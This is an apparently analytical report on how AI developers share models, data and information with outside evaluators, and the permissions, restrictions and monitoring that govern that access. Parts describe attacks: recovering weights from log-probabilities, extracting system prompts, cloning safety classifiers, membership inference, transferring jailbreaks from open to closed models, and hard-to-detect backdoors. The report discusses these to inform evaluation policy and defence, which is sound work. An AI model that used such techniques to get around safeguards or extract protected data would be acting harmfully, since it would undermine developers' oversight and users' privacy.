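When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the service found the same words in the training data and linked to the original web page. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and acknowledge that the service makes private or copyrighted text in the data easier to find. A closed developer could run the same system, since only the provider needs to hold the data.

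Bucknall and Trager suggest a more restricted option, which is to allow a limited number of queries about whether a given string is in the dataset. An evaluator could use these queries to check whether a test's questions were in the training data. This would be useful because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and tests. However, a "no" would rule out only the exact wording, and the model might still have been trained on a paraphrase.

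Without a limit on queries, someone who knew the opening of a private document could recover more of it by guessing each next word until the answer was "yes". At 20 guesses per word, recovering 500 words would take 10,000 queries. A limit of 100 would stop this after about five words and still let an evaluator check 100 test questions.

Developers can also describe the data without letting anyone search it. Anderljung and colleagues think evaluators may not need the data itself if they know where it came from, how the developer cleaned it and what it contains. Whether that is enough depends on the question. Evaluators might use the share of virology papers to help predict how well a model answers questions about viruses, but they couldn't use it to check whether the data included a particular exam question.

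### Grades of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that a company could give evaluators into four types and three levels. "Dual-use" information has both legitimate and harmful uses. This is a shortened version of their scheme:

| Type | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included | Share of dual-use data; estimate of how much got past filters | Composition in figures; methods of collecting and filtering; controlled queries |
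| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; sampling settings | Design of the agent scaffolding |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the company's own tests, including conflicting results | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Error rates, thresholds, design of filters | Direct access to classifiers; data used to train refusals |

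Even the comprehensive level doesn't include the full training dataset, so the public gets more data from Apertus than a trusted evaluator would get under this scheme. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had gone beyond the minimal level for training data. Direct access to classifiers seems out of place among types of information, since it lets an evaluator run a model.

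Evaluators have to take much of this information on trust. For example, OpenAI assured the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR couldn't check it the way it could have checked a claim about the model's answers. Full reports and transcripts make checking easier, though they may contain dangerous details that the company would want to remove.

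Public disclosure is generally poor. Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators, including whether they reveal the system prompt and give outsiders access to training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though changes to the indicators and the list of companies may explain some of the fall. Training data was among the least transparent topics.

Developers that publish their weights don't always document their models well. Among developers whose main models were open, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Anyone can inspect the weights of a DeepSeek model, for example, but the public knows little about the data used to train it.

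### Can a developer share one part without revealing another?

The table treats aspects as separate, but Kembery and colleagues argue that one can reveal another. In some cases this is certain. For example, anyone who can run the weights can calculate the activations and outputs, so a developer can't publish a working model and keep its activations secret.

In other cases, people have to infer what they can't see. They have used log-probabilities to recover part of a model's weights. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its system prompt. Each blocked request reveals one of a classifier's decisions, and someone who collected enough decisions could train a model to imitate the classifier.

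Banaei and colleagues tested whether they could use a model's log-probabilities to identify documents it was trained on. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to train on. A document can be likely because it is easy to predict, so the best methods compared the model with a reference model that hadn't trained on the document.

This worked badly for single documents. The main test used 4,832 of the pairs, in which one document had appeared in training exactly once and the other never. The reference was the institute's original run, which no real attacker would have. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents absent from training, the standard method caught 3.8% of those used in training, and the best variant caught 31.4%. If 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, that variant would correctly flag about 31 and wrongly flag 99.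 A yes-or-no query to the developer's dataset would be far more reliable.

Collections of documents were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the usual 5% significance level. A publisher with hundreds of articles might therefore detect training that the author of one article couldn't, provided the publisher also had similar articles that the model hadn't seen. Repetition also helped. For scientific papers, the method began to catch most of those the model had trained on somewhere between four and eight appearances in the training data. These results come from one model with a billion parameters, and training data may be easier or harder to detect in larger models.

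Leaks of this kind don't change the entries in the table. A model's outputs can show that its training data included a set of articles, but that doesn't let anyone sample from the articles. One kind of access often can't replace another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Evaluators who could only prompt the model would find a backdoor very hard to detect, even with the full dataset.

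The objection does show that the rows can't be treated as independent. The table lists what each kind of access provides directly, which is the minimum a recipient can learn. How much more they can learn depends on what else they have. In Banaei and colleagues' tests, methods without a reference model did little better than chance on single documents. Detecting a collection took 87 matched pairs when the reference was a published snapshot from before the final stage, and 14 when it was a model that had repeated that stage on the same data in a different order. A company that publishes a snapshot but keeps its later training data secret therefore helps outsiders find out what that data contained.

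## How permissions and restrictions are attached to access

After choosing which parts of a model to share, a developer still has to control what people do with them, using permissions or usage restrictions. A permission is something the interface lets a user do. A usage restriction is something the user has agreed not to do, whether or not the interface would allow it. For example, customers can't read GPT-6 Astra's log-probabilities because OpenAI's interface doesn't return them. They could save a million of the model's answers and train a competing model on them, but they have agreed not to.

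Withholding a permission stops everyone, including people with good reasons, while a restriction stops only people who keep their word or fear getting caught. But a restriction can depend on things that software can't detect, such as a user's purpose. For example, a contract can let a chemist ask about a toxin for a safety manual and forbid the same question from someone who wants to poison people, even though a filter would receive identical text from both.

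OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid people to "programmatically extract data or Output". A researcher who used a script to collect 30,000 answers from the chat window would break that rule. OpenAI sells automated sampling through its API, under separate business terms.

### How providers enforce their terms

The most reliable way to restrict a function is to leave it out of the interface. Filters are less reliable because they can miss harmful requests and block harmless ones.

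Rate limits restrict how many answers an account can get in a given period. With a limit of 1,000 answers per account per day, an evaluator with one account needs 30 days to collect 30,000 answers. Someone copying the model through 2,000 fake accounts could collect two million in one day. The limit hinders the honest evaluator more, unless the provider can find out who is behind the accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans people from creating multiple accounts to avoid detection, but Anthropic can enforce this only after it notices that the accounts are connected.

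Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives security professionals models with fewer safeguards, checks applicants' identities. It asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also supply details such as a business registration number.

Vetting establishes who applied for access, but someone else may be using the account a month later. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how, in August 2025, attackers stole the login tokens of Drift, a chatbot connected to companies' Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. Anthropic limits this risk by requiring organisations in its programme to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

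Providers can also limit access by time and place, for example by setting an account to expire when an evaluation ends or by offering a model only in certain countries.

Monitoring lets a provider notice when someone breaks a rule that the interface doesn't enforce. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation with its GPT-5.6 models to detect information related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. On two of the three models, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activations as it writes. It can pause a suspicious answer until a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. A user's behaviour can also lead OpenAI to review their other conversations and suspend the account.

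Such monitoring usually requires the provider to keep records. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its cyber programme, with exemptions for some organisations. Retention can be a problem for evaluators, because a secret test is less useful once its questions are on the developer's servers.

### Which controls work for each style

| Access | Controls that work | How the provider might notice a breach | What ending access does |
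|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling through an interface | Filters, rate limits, identity checks, terms of use | Classifiers and logs of prompts and answers | Stops new answers, but users keep those they saved |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | Screening of training data, tests of the finished model | Failed tests, and monitoring of the model in use | Disables the model, unless the user has downloaded it |
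| Inspecting on the provider's servers | A fixed list of operations, limits on how much comes back | Review of the requested experiments | Stops new experiments, but users keep earlier results |
| Modifying on the provider's servers | A separate copy of the model, tests before wider use | Logs of each change | Lets the provider restore the original |
| Any style, with downloaded weights | A licence | Public use, or a tip-off | Removes the right to use the weights, but not the ability |

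Misuse is probably easiest to notice in sampling, because the provider receives every prompt and can read every answer. It is harder to notice in inspecting. A researcher training a probe and a competitor trying to work out a layer's weights might both request thousands of activations, and the calculations that distinguish them happen later on their own computers.

A provider can end hosted access quickly, even if users have followed the rules. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service for what it says are practical reasons. Governments can also force a provider to act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes a US order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both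 models for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying, when Fable 5 had been out for three days.

Neither the company nor the government could have done this with a model that people had already downloaded. Every control in the table except the licence requires the provider to run the model, so only the licence applies to people who run it themselves.

Vetting the recipients doesn't solve this problem, because a single leak is enough. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its language model, to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Suppose a developer sends weights to 1,000 researchers and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is

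$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If the same 1,000 people had hosted access and each had a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, the provider would expect one offender and could close that person's account.

A licence usually deters large companies, because a developer can sue one whose public product breaks the terms. It is less likely to deter criminals. Hurel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing messages that was launched in 2023. Its creator claimed to have built it by fine-tuning GPT-J, a freely downloadable model, on data about malware. A stricter licence would hardly have deterred someone who was already selling tools to criminals.

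### What the texts forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Customers also may not use outputs to create training data, give feedback or choose tasks for models that compete with OpenAI's. The company gives much the same safety reason for banning distillation as Anthropic does. It grants some partners exceptions limited to approved uses, and people can appeal enforcement decisions they think are wrong.

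Open-weight licences tend to focus more on competitors. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out "must request a license from Meta". The licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which lists forbidden uses and denies people and companies based in the EU the rights to any multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle more than text. They may still use other companies' products that contain those models.

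The Chinese developer Moonshot AI sets a revenue threshold in the licence for its Kimi K3 model. A business that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months (licence quoted in Willison, 2026). This clause and Meta's threshold of 700 million users protect the developers' business but do little against misuse, since fraudsters are unlikely to have that many users.

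Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company doesn't remove the developer's licence conditions. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, warns that a standard cloud contract doesn't satisfy a developer's requirements, such as a limit on users. It also compared eight developers' licences and found that no two model families had identical terms.

The MIT Licence, a permissive licence that DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025, allows people "to deal in the Software without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copies. The licence doesn't forbid specific uses, so someone who used the model to commit fraud would be breaking the law without violating the licence.

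| Text | Operative words | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | No "circumventing our safeguards" | Close the account |
| Llama 4 licence | Very large companies "must request a license from Meta" | Go to court, if it finds out |
| MIT Licence | "without restriction" | Go to court over a missing notice |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access | Put the ordinary safeguards back |

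### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

In security work, attackers and defenders often make the same requests. For example, a company may need a working attack to find out whether a flaw in its software is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer vetted users models that refuse fewer requests.

Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
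|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of power grids or payment systems | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

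The programme's limit on users is a permission, because software enforces it. If an organisation using the API exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users falls back within it. The rule against serving customers without approval is a restriction, because a security firm could break it by passing on Claude's work, perhaps without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic treats this as grounds for removal. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* has a similar rule against extending access to outside users or customers' products.

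OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described two ways to reduce safeguards. For approved users of GPT-5.5, the classifiers around the model refused fewer requests. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to be much more capable. An evaluator comparing the two would need to know about both methods, because a difference in answers could come from the classifiers or from the weights.

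OpenAI and Anthropic began with different ideas about how many people should qualify. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's expanding programme with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations could use. By October, individual researchers could apply to Anthropic for newer Mythos models with reduced cyber safeguards.

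Anthropic still decides who qualifies. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave reasons it might refuse an organisation, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It was also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. RUSI's commentary asks who sets such tiers, by what published criteria, and what an applicant can do about a refusal. Anthropic has partly answered these questions by publishing the evidence it wants and letting applicants reapply after seven days. Shevlane's suggestion that governments or independent bodies could set the terms has mostly not been adopted, although the US government now takes part in reviews for the highest tier.

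### Getting results without seeing the model

A developer can also run outsiders' experiments on its own computers, as NDIF does with open-weight models. NDIF lets users save any values they like, but a developer that keeps its weights private would have to be stricter about what it sends back.

A limit on the size of results protects large secrets much better than small ones. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes, and each experiment may return one kilobyte. Copying the weights out directly would take 200 million experiments, or more than six years at one per second. Copying a two-kilobyte system prompt would take only two experiments. The limit also can't rule out the shortcuts researchers have found for inferring weights from outputs and activations.

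This arrangement hides the model from the evaluator, but the developer can see the evaluator's code and questions. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, can protect both sides. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and release only the score.
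2. The hardware loads the program and issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly what it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and sends out the score.

Both sides have to trust the maker of the hardware and the program they agreed on. Attackers can sometimes learn an enclave's secrets from side channels, such as how long a calculation takes, or by tampering with the hardware. Large models are harder to protect because they run on many chips, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. A fixed program also suits a standard test better than exploratory research, in which each result may suggest an unplanned experiment. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves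 and "no-export environments" for access to weights but report no trial of either on a leading model.

For training data, they suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to an answer so that it reveals very little about any single document. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one document. A method *M* gives this protection if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

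A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. Suppose an evaluator asks how many training documents mention a certain virus, and the true number is 412. Adding or removing one document changes the count by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*. If *ε* is 0.5, the answer will be within about 6 of the true number 95% of the time.

That is accurate enough to estimate how much text about the virus the model was trained on, but it can't replace yes-or-no queries about particular test questions. The developer also has to limit repeated queries. If the evaluator asked the same question 100 times and got fresh noise each time, the average would almost certainly be within 1 of 412, and the guarantee would weaken to an *ε* of 50.

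### RUSI's map of the risks

In a May 2026 RUSI report, Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access could contribute to eight security problems. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. "Manipulation" means altering the model itself, while "bypass" means getting around its safeguards. "Lingering access" is access that continues after it should have ended. In the table, H, M and L stand for high, medium and low, and a dash means no rating.

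| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Use for attacks | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Changing internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
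| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and scaffolding | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

A high rating means that the access is a main route to the problem, which would be much harder to cause without it. It doesn't mean that an evaluator is likely to cause the problem. Changing internals has four high ratings, the most of any kind of access, and Hurel and colleagues call it the riskiest. They consider prompts and outputs, along with evaluation data, the least risky overall. Configuration looks safer than either by a simple count, since it has no high ratings.

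Despite the high rating for bypassing safeguards through prompts, giving one more evaluator ordinary access to a released model adds very little risk, because millions of customers can already send prompts to released models. This reasoning doesn't apply to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

The row for changing internals is also broad because it combines fine-tuning with direct changes to weights and activations. A customer who uploads 50 examples to a screened service gets the same ratings as a person who can overwrite any weight. A developer deciding whether to offer hosted fine-tuning would need to separate the two kinds of access.

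The ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including some from leading AI companies. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models. The ratings are a reasonable checklist for drafting an agreement, but they aren't measurements and shouldn't be added up.

For most of the problems, the report then lists technical, procedural and contractual controls. For lingering access, for example, it lists credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for ending an evaluation and a contract with an end date. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, and both sides share the contractual ones. The list includes isolated fine-tuning as a control against bypassing safeguards, but it has no entry for manipulation, one of the main dangers of the access that the report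 rates as riskiest.

### Do these terms deter honest research?

To test whether a model's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to get past them. OpenAI prohibits this in general terms, and Anthropic prohibits it "without prior authorization". Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such rules discourage good-faith research, because researchers fear that a company will close their accounts or sue them. They also argued that companies' own research programmes don't remove the problem, because the company chooses who takes part.

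OpenAI's current policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" but prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and they define neither term. If a researcher sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and counts the refusals, the researcher could reasonably call this a benchmark and OpenAI a safety test. A cautious university lawyer might tell the researcher to ask OpenAI first, which would give the company a say in who studies its products.

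Approval under a programme for vetted users may not cover every kind of testing. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the safeguards on cybersecurity, and the company's usage policy still applies in full. An approved tester can use Claude to attack a bank's computers with the bank's consent, but needs separate authorisation to jailbreak Claude.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies commit to two kinds of safe harbour. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules, such as reporting a flaw to the company before publishing it. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting independent institutions vouch for the researchers. Researchers would need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help them much if they can no longer use the model.

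Companies already make similar promises to people who look for flaws in ordinary software, so the legal part seems easy to justify. The technical part is harder because criminals can also claim to be researchers. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts for trying to bypass safeguards, and 100 belong to genuine researchers. A check that correctly accepts 90% of the researchers and wrongly accepts 2% of everyone else would protect 90 researchers and 198 other people. Letting researchers register before they start would reduce the errors, but somebody would have to decide who may register, and an independent body would be better placed to do that than the company under study.

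It is hard to know how much research the rules prevent, since people rarely write about projects they decided not to start. Some researchers can avoid these rules by studying open-weight models, but the results may not apply to the closed products that most people use.

The contract terms that Hurel and colleagues recommend include safe-harbour clauses and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours. The safe-harbour clauses would protect evaluators who have a contract, but not independent researchers with ordinary accounts, who have more reason to worry about suspension.

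## Ranking access by depth, and what research each depth allows

Several researchers have proposed ladders that rank access from shallow to deep, because a full list of permissions is precise but slow to read. A ladder would let an evaluator state briefly how much access a developer gave, and let a regulator require a minimum without naming every function of an interface.

### Black, grey and white boxes

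The usual terms come from software testing, where a black-box test runs a program without looking at its code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied them to AI and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box":

- Black-box access means sending inputs and analysing the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information about the internals, such as sampling probabilities or some activations.
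- De facto white-box access lets auditors run any process they like on the model but not copy its weights.
- White-box access is unrestricted and includes weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning.
- Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

Each step down the first four lines allows more techniques. With black-box access, an auditor can run standard tests and search for harmful prompts by trial and error. Probabilities can guide that search because they show whether a change to the prompt made the harmful answer more likely. Gradients make the search even more efficient because they indicate which changes to try first.

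Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access mainly on the grounds that a limited number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. A thousand conversations without flattery wouldn't rule it out in others. It would be stronger evidence if no probe could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model can't adapt to information it doesn't represent. The strength of that evidence would still depend on the probe, since a simple one can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

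Outside-the-box access doesn't fit in a ranking by depth, because someone could have all of a developer's documents without ever having run the model. It does allow reviews of data and methods that white-box access doesn't. The distinction between de facto and full white-box access is more useful. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, both allow the same tests, but only full white-box access lets the auditor copy the weights.

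The ranking also leaves out what auditors can do with other models. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods to find prompts that worked against an open model, then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. An auditor with black-box access to one model can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access by working on another.

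### Release gradients

A release gradient ranks the ways a developer can publish a system. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) presented one based on systems from 2018 to 2022. Later in 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposed a version with seven numbered levels.

| Solaiman's six levels | Brammer's nearest levels |
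|---|---|
| Fully closed | 0: Fully closed; 1: Paper publication |
| Gradual or staged release | None |
| Hosted access, such as a chat page | None |
| Cloud-based or API access | 2: Query API; 3: Modular API |
| Downloadable | 4: Gated download; 5: Non-gated download |
| Fully open | 6: Fully open |

Staged release fits awkwardly in a ranking by depth because it describes a timetable. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Solaiman classes GPT-2 as a staged release because it first came out that way, but notes that it might count as downloadable today.

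Gating, or limiting access to selected people, is harder to rank by depth. Solaiman treats it as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads, while Brammer gives gated downloads a level of their own. Suppose 50 approved researchers can download one model and anyone can use another through an API. Brammer's scale ranks access to the first model higher, even though a researcher outside the 50 can't use it at all and can do quite a lot with the second. A scale that combines what people can do with who can do it will often produce rankings like this.

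Brammer used a working group, surveys and interviews to assess six kinds of risk across the levels. The group judged that four of them, including malicious use, rise with access. It expected a "race to the bottom", in which developers cut corners on safety, to get worse at the highest levels if the winner takes the whole market. The risk of reinforcing social bias went up and down across the levels. These are partly expert judgements, but they suggest that even risk doesn't always rise with access.

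Deeper access can also be too expensive. In early 2025, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al.) estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware took at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At full precision and with the longest inputs, it took 12 chips, or about $300,000. The same model cost $16 per million output tokens through an API. With $5,000, a laboratory could buy about 310 million output tokens or rent some chips for a while, but it could not buy even one chip.

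### Three levels for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues designed their ladder for people who test models for dangerous abilities. It combines access to the model with information and time. They match its levels, AL1 to AL3, to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before. This table shortens their lists:

| | AL1: black-box | AL2 adds: grey-box | AL3 adds: white-box |
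|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Sampling, chain of thought, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, a switch for safety classifiers | Fine-tuning on custom data, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss; full access to classifiers |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool configurations, sampling settings, methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, design of agent scaffolding, full test reports |
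| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, and AL2 for significant increases in ability. AL3 might suit a much more capable model whose release depends on the evaluation results. In January 2026, they thought companies could clearly provide AL2, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

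The ladder ranks access by how far into the model an evaluator can see, which is a poor guide to how much harm the access could do. The lowest level already includes a helpful-only model and a way to turn off the classifiers. Developers have good reason to guard both more closely than log-probabilities, which appear only at AL2 even though OpenAI let ordinary customers see them in 2023.

The levels also don't quite match the scheme they are based on. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box access, but activations first appear in AL3, not AL2. AL1 is supposed to come with minimal information, but it includes the design and performance of safety filters, which count as substantial information on their own disclosure scale. They call the levels a starting point and expect to correct them.

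Researchers classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues put all of it in their two white-box categories. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom loss as white-box. Their division seems better, because a customer who uploads 50 examples to a hosted service can't see the model's internals or choose the loss. It has no obvious place for reinforcement fine-tuning, though, since the customer writes the grader and the provider writes the loss. Tinker is also hard to classify. Its users can write their own loss, which this scheme counts as white-box access, but they can't see activations, which an evaluator with only grey-box access might see.

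### Why some offers cannot be ranked

The two rankings differ when one service returns logits but doesn't allow fine-tuning, and another allows fine-tuning on custom data but returns only text. The second would rank higher in Casper and colleagues' table. Charnock and colleagues would call both grey-box, but neither would qualify for AL2, which requires both fine-tuning and log-probabilities.

One set of permissions is deeper than another for every purpose only if it includes all of the other's permissions and at least one more. Neither of these two services meets that condition. Assigning points to each permission and adding them up would produce a ranking, but the number of points logits should get would depend on the research.

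Bucknall and Trager list 19 forms of access: three of sampling, three of fine-tuning, five of inspecting, four of modifying and four under "meta". If a developer can grant or refuse each one separately, there are

$$2^{19} = 524{,}288$$

possible combinations. A ladder that adds one form at a time has only 20 rungs, counting no access at all. Now pick two combinations at random. For the second to contain the first, no form may be in the first and missing from the second. Each form has a three in four chance of meeting this condition, so the chance for all 19 is (3/4)^19, or about 0.4%. The containment could also run the other way, which gives

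$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{19} \approx 0.0085$$

More than 99% of random pairs therefore have no order.

This calculation exaggerates the problem, because developers don't choose permissions at random. Many combinations would be pointless, and some permissions come together. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and has the hardware to run them gets all 15 forms outside "meta" at once. But a company might plausibly offer logits without fine-tuning, or fine-tuning without logits.

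### Where a ladder is enough

A regulator can't write rules for half a million combinations, and few readers of an evaluation want to read through 19 checkboxes. Casper and colleagues argue that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had. Readers of a report labeled "black-box" already know that the auditors didn't examine the model's internals.

Ranking access by depth works well for setting a minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that every informative audit needs at least that much. Auditors can use it on any kind of model, and their results show how the system behaves. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access and how to write standard procedures for each level.

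A ladder is also enough when one offer contains the other, as with downloadable weights and a text-only API for the same model. It isn't enough for planning an experiment or working out why an evaluator found nothing. The simplest fix is to name the level and then the exceptions, for example "AL1 plus log-probabilities, but no checkpoints". Charnock and colleagues allow for this, saying that companies needn't offer the same level of model access, information and time, and inviting readers to pick items from the underlying list.

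### What 66 safety papers used

If depth were a single scale, each field of research would need everything that shallower fields need, plus something more. Bucknall and Trager's review gives some idea of whether this is true. It covered safety papers that five AI companies and research groups had published since 2020, along with papers that cited them, and recorded how the researchers got access to the models they studied.

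| Field | Internal access | API only | Open models | A mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All papers | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

"Internal access" means the researchers or their organisation built the model. "Alignment" covers attempts to make models more helpful, honest and harmless, while "robustness" covers resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs. No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone.

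Almost every paper sampled from a model, but other kinds of access varied by field. Nearly three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. Interpretability papers were the most likely to inspect or modify internals, slightly favoring activations. Evaluation papers used little beyond basic sampling and model families, and robustness papers often used logits and supervised fine-tuning. Sampling works well as the lowest level of a ranking, but the further access used in alignment and interpretability looks more like two separate kinds than two successive levels.

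The interface Bucknall and Trager recommend for researchers provides some support for a middle level of access. It combines logits, a choice of sampling algorithms and at least supervised fine-tuning, which is close to the model access in AL2. This support isn't independent, because Charnock and colleagues drew on Bucknall and Trager's work.

The count of 32 papers with internal access largely reflects how Bucknall and Trager chose the sample. They found 30 of the papers by searching the five organisations' own publications. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 used internal access. Of the 18 academic papers, only one did, while ten used open models, five used an API and two used a mix. The academic figures are a better guide to how outsiders work, though they cover only 18 papers.

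The zeros in the API column don't prove that this research was impossible through an API. A company's researchers had no reason to use a competitor's API when they could study their own model. Published papers also leave out the projects that people abandoned because they couldn't get access.

### What 12 researchers said they needed

Interviews can reveal some of the projects that researchers didn't pursue because they lacked access. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees, all mainly academics, said access often determined whether they pursued a project. One had wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning.

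Seven interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in large models. One interviewee studied how models keep track of temporary names, as when a user says that X will stand for sunflowers and then talks about X. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models that the researcher could have examined in detail struggled with it. There was therefore less reason to study how those models did it, and deep access to them couldn't replace access to a strong model.

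Another interviewee had tried using a language model's feedback to improve language models, with mediocre results on an older OpenAI model. The release of ChatGPT through the API prompted the team to think about the project again, although their style of access was still sampling. Rankings of access by depth usually leave out which model a researcher can use, but for these two researchers the model mattered more than the depth of access.

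People who worked on evaluations were the most satisfied with sampling. One said there was still "lots of low-hanging fruit" in testing models through inputs and outputs. Some expected such testing to become insufficient as models grew more capable and could misbehave in more ways. An interpretability researcher wanted "full code access" to the model. But several interviewees doubted that existing interpretability methods could support confident claims about safety, or would even work on the largest models.

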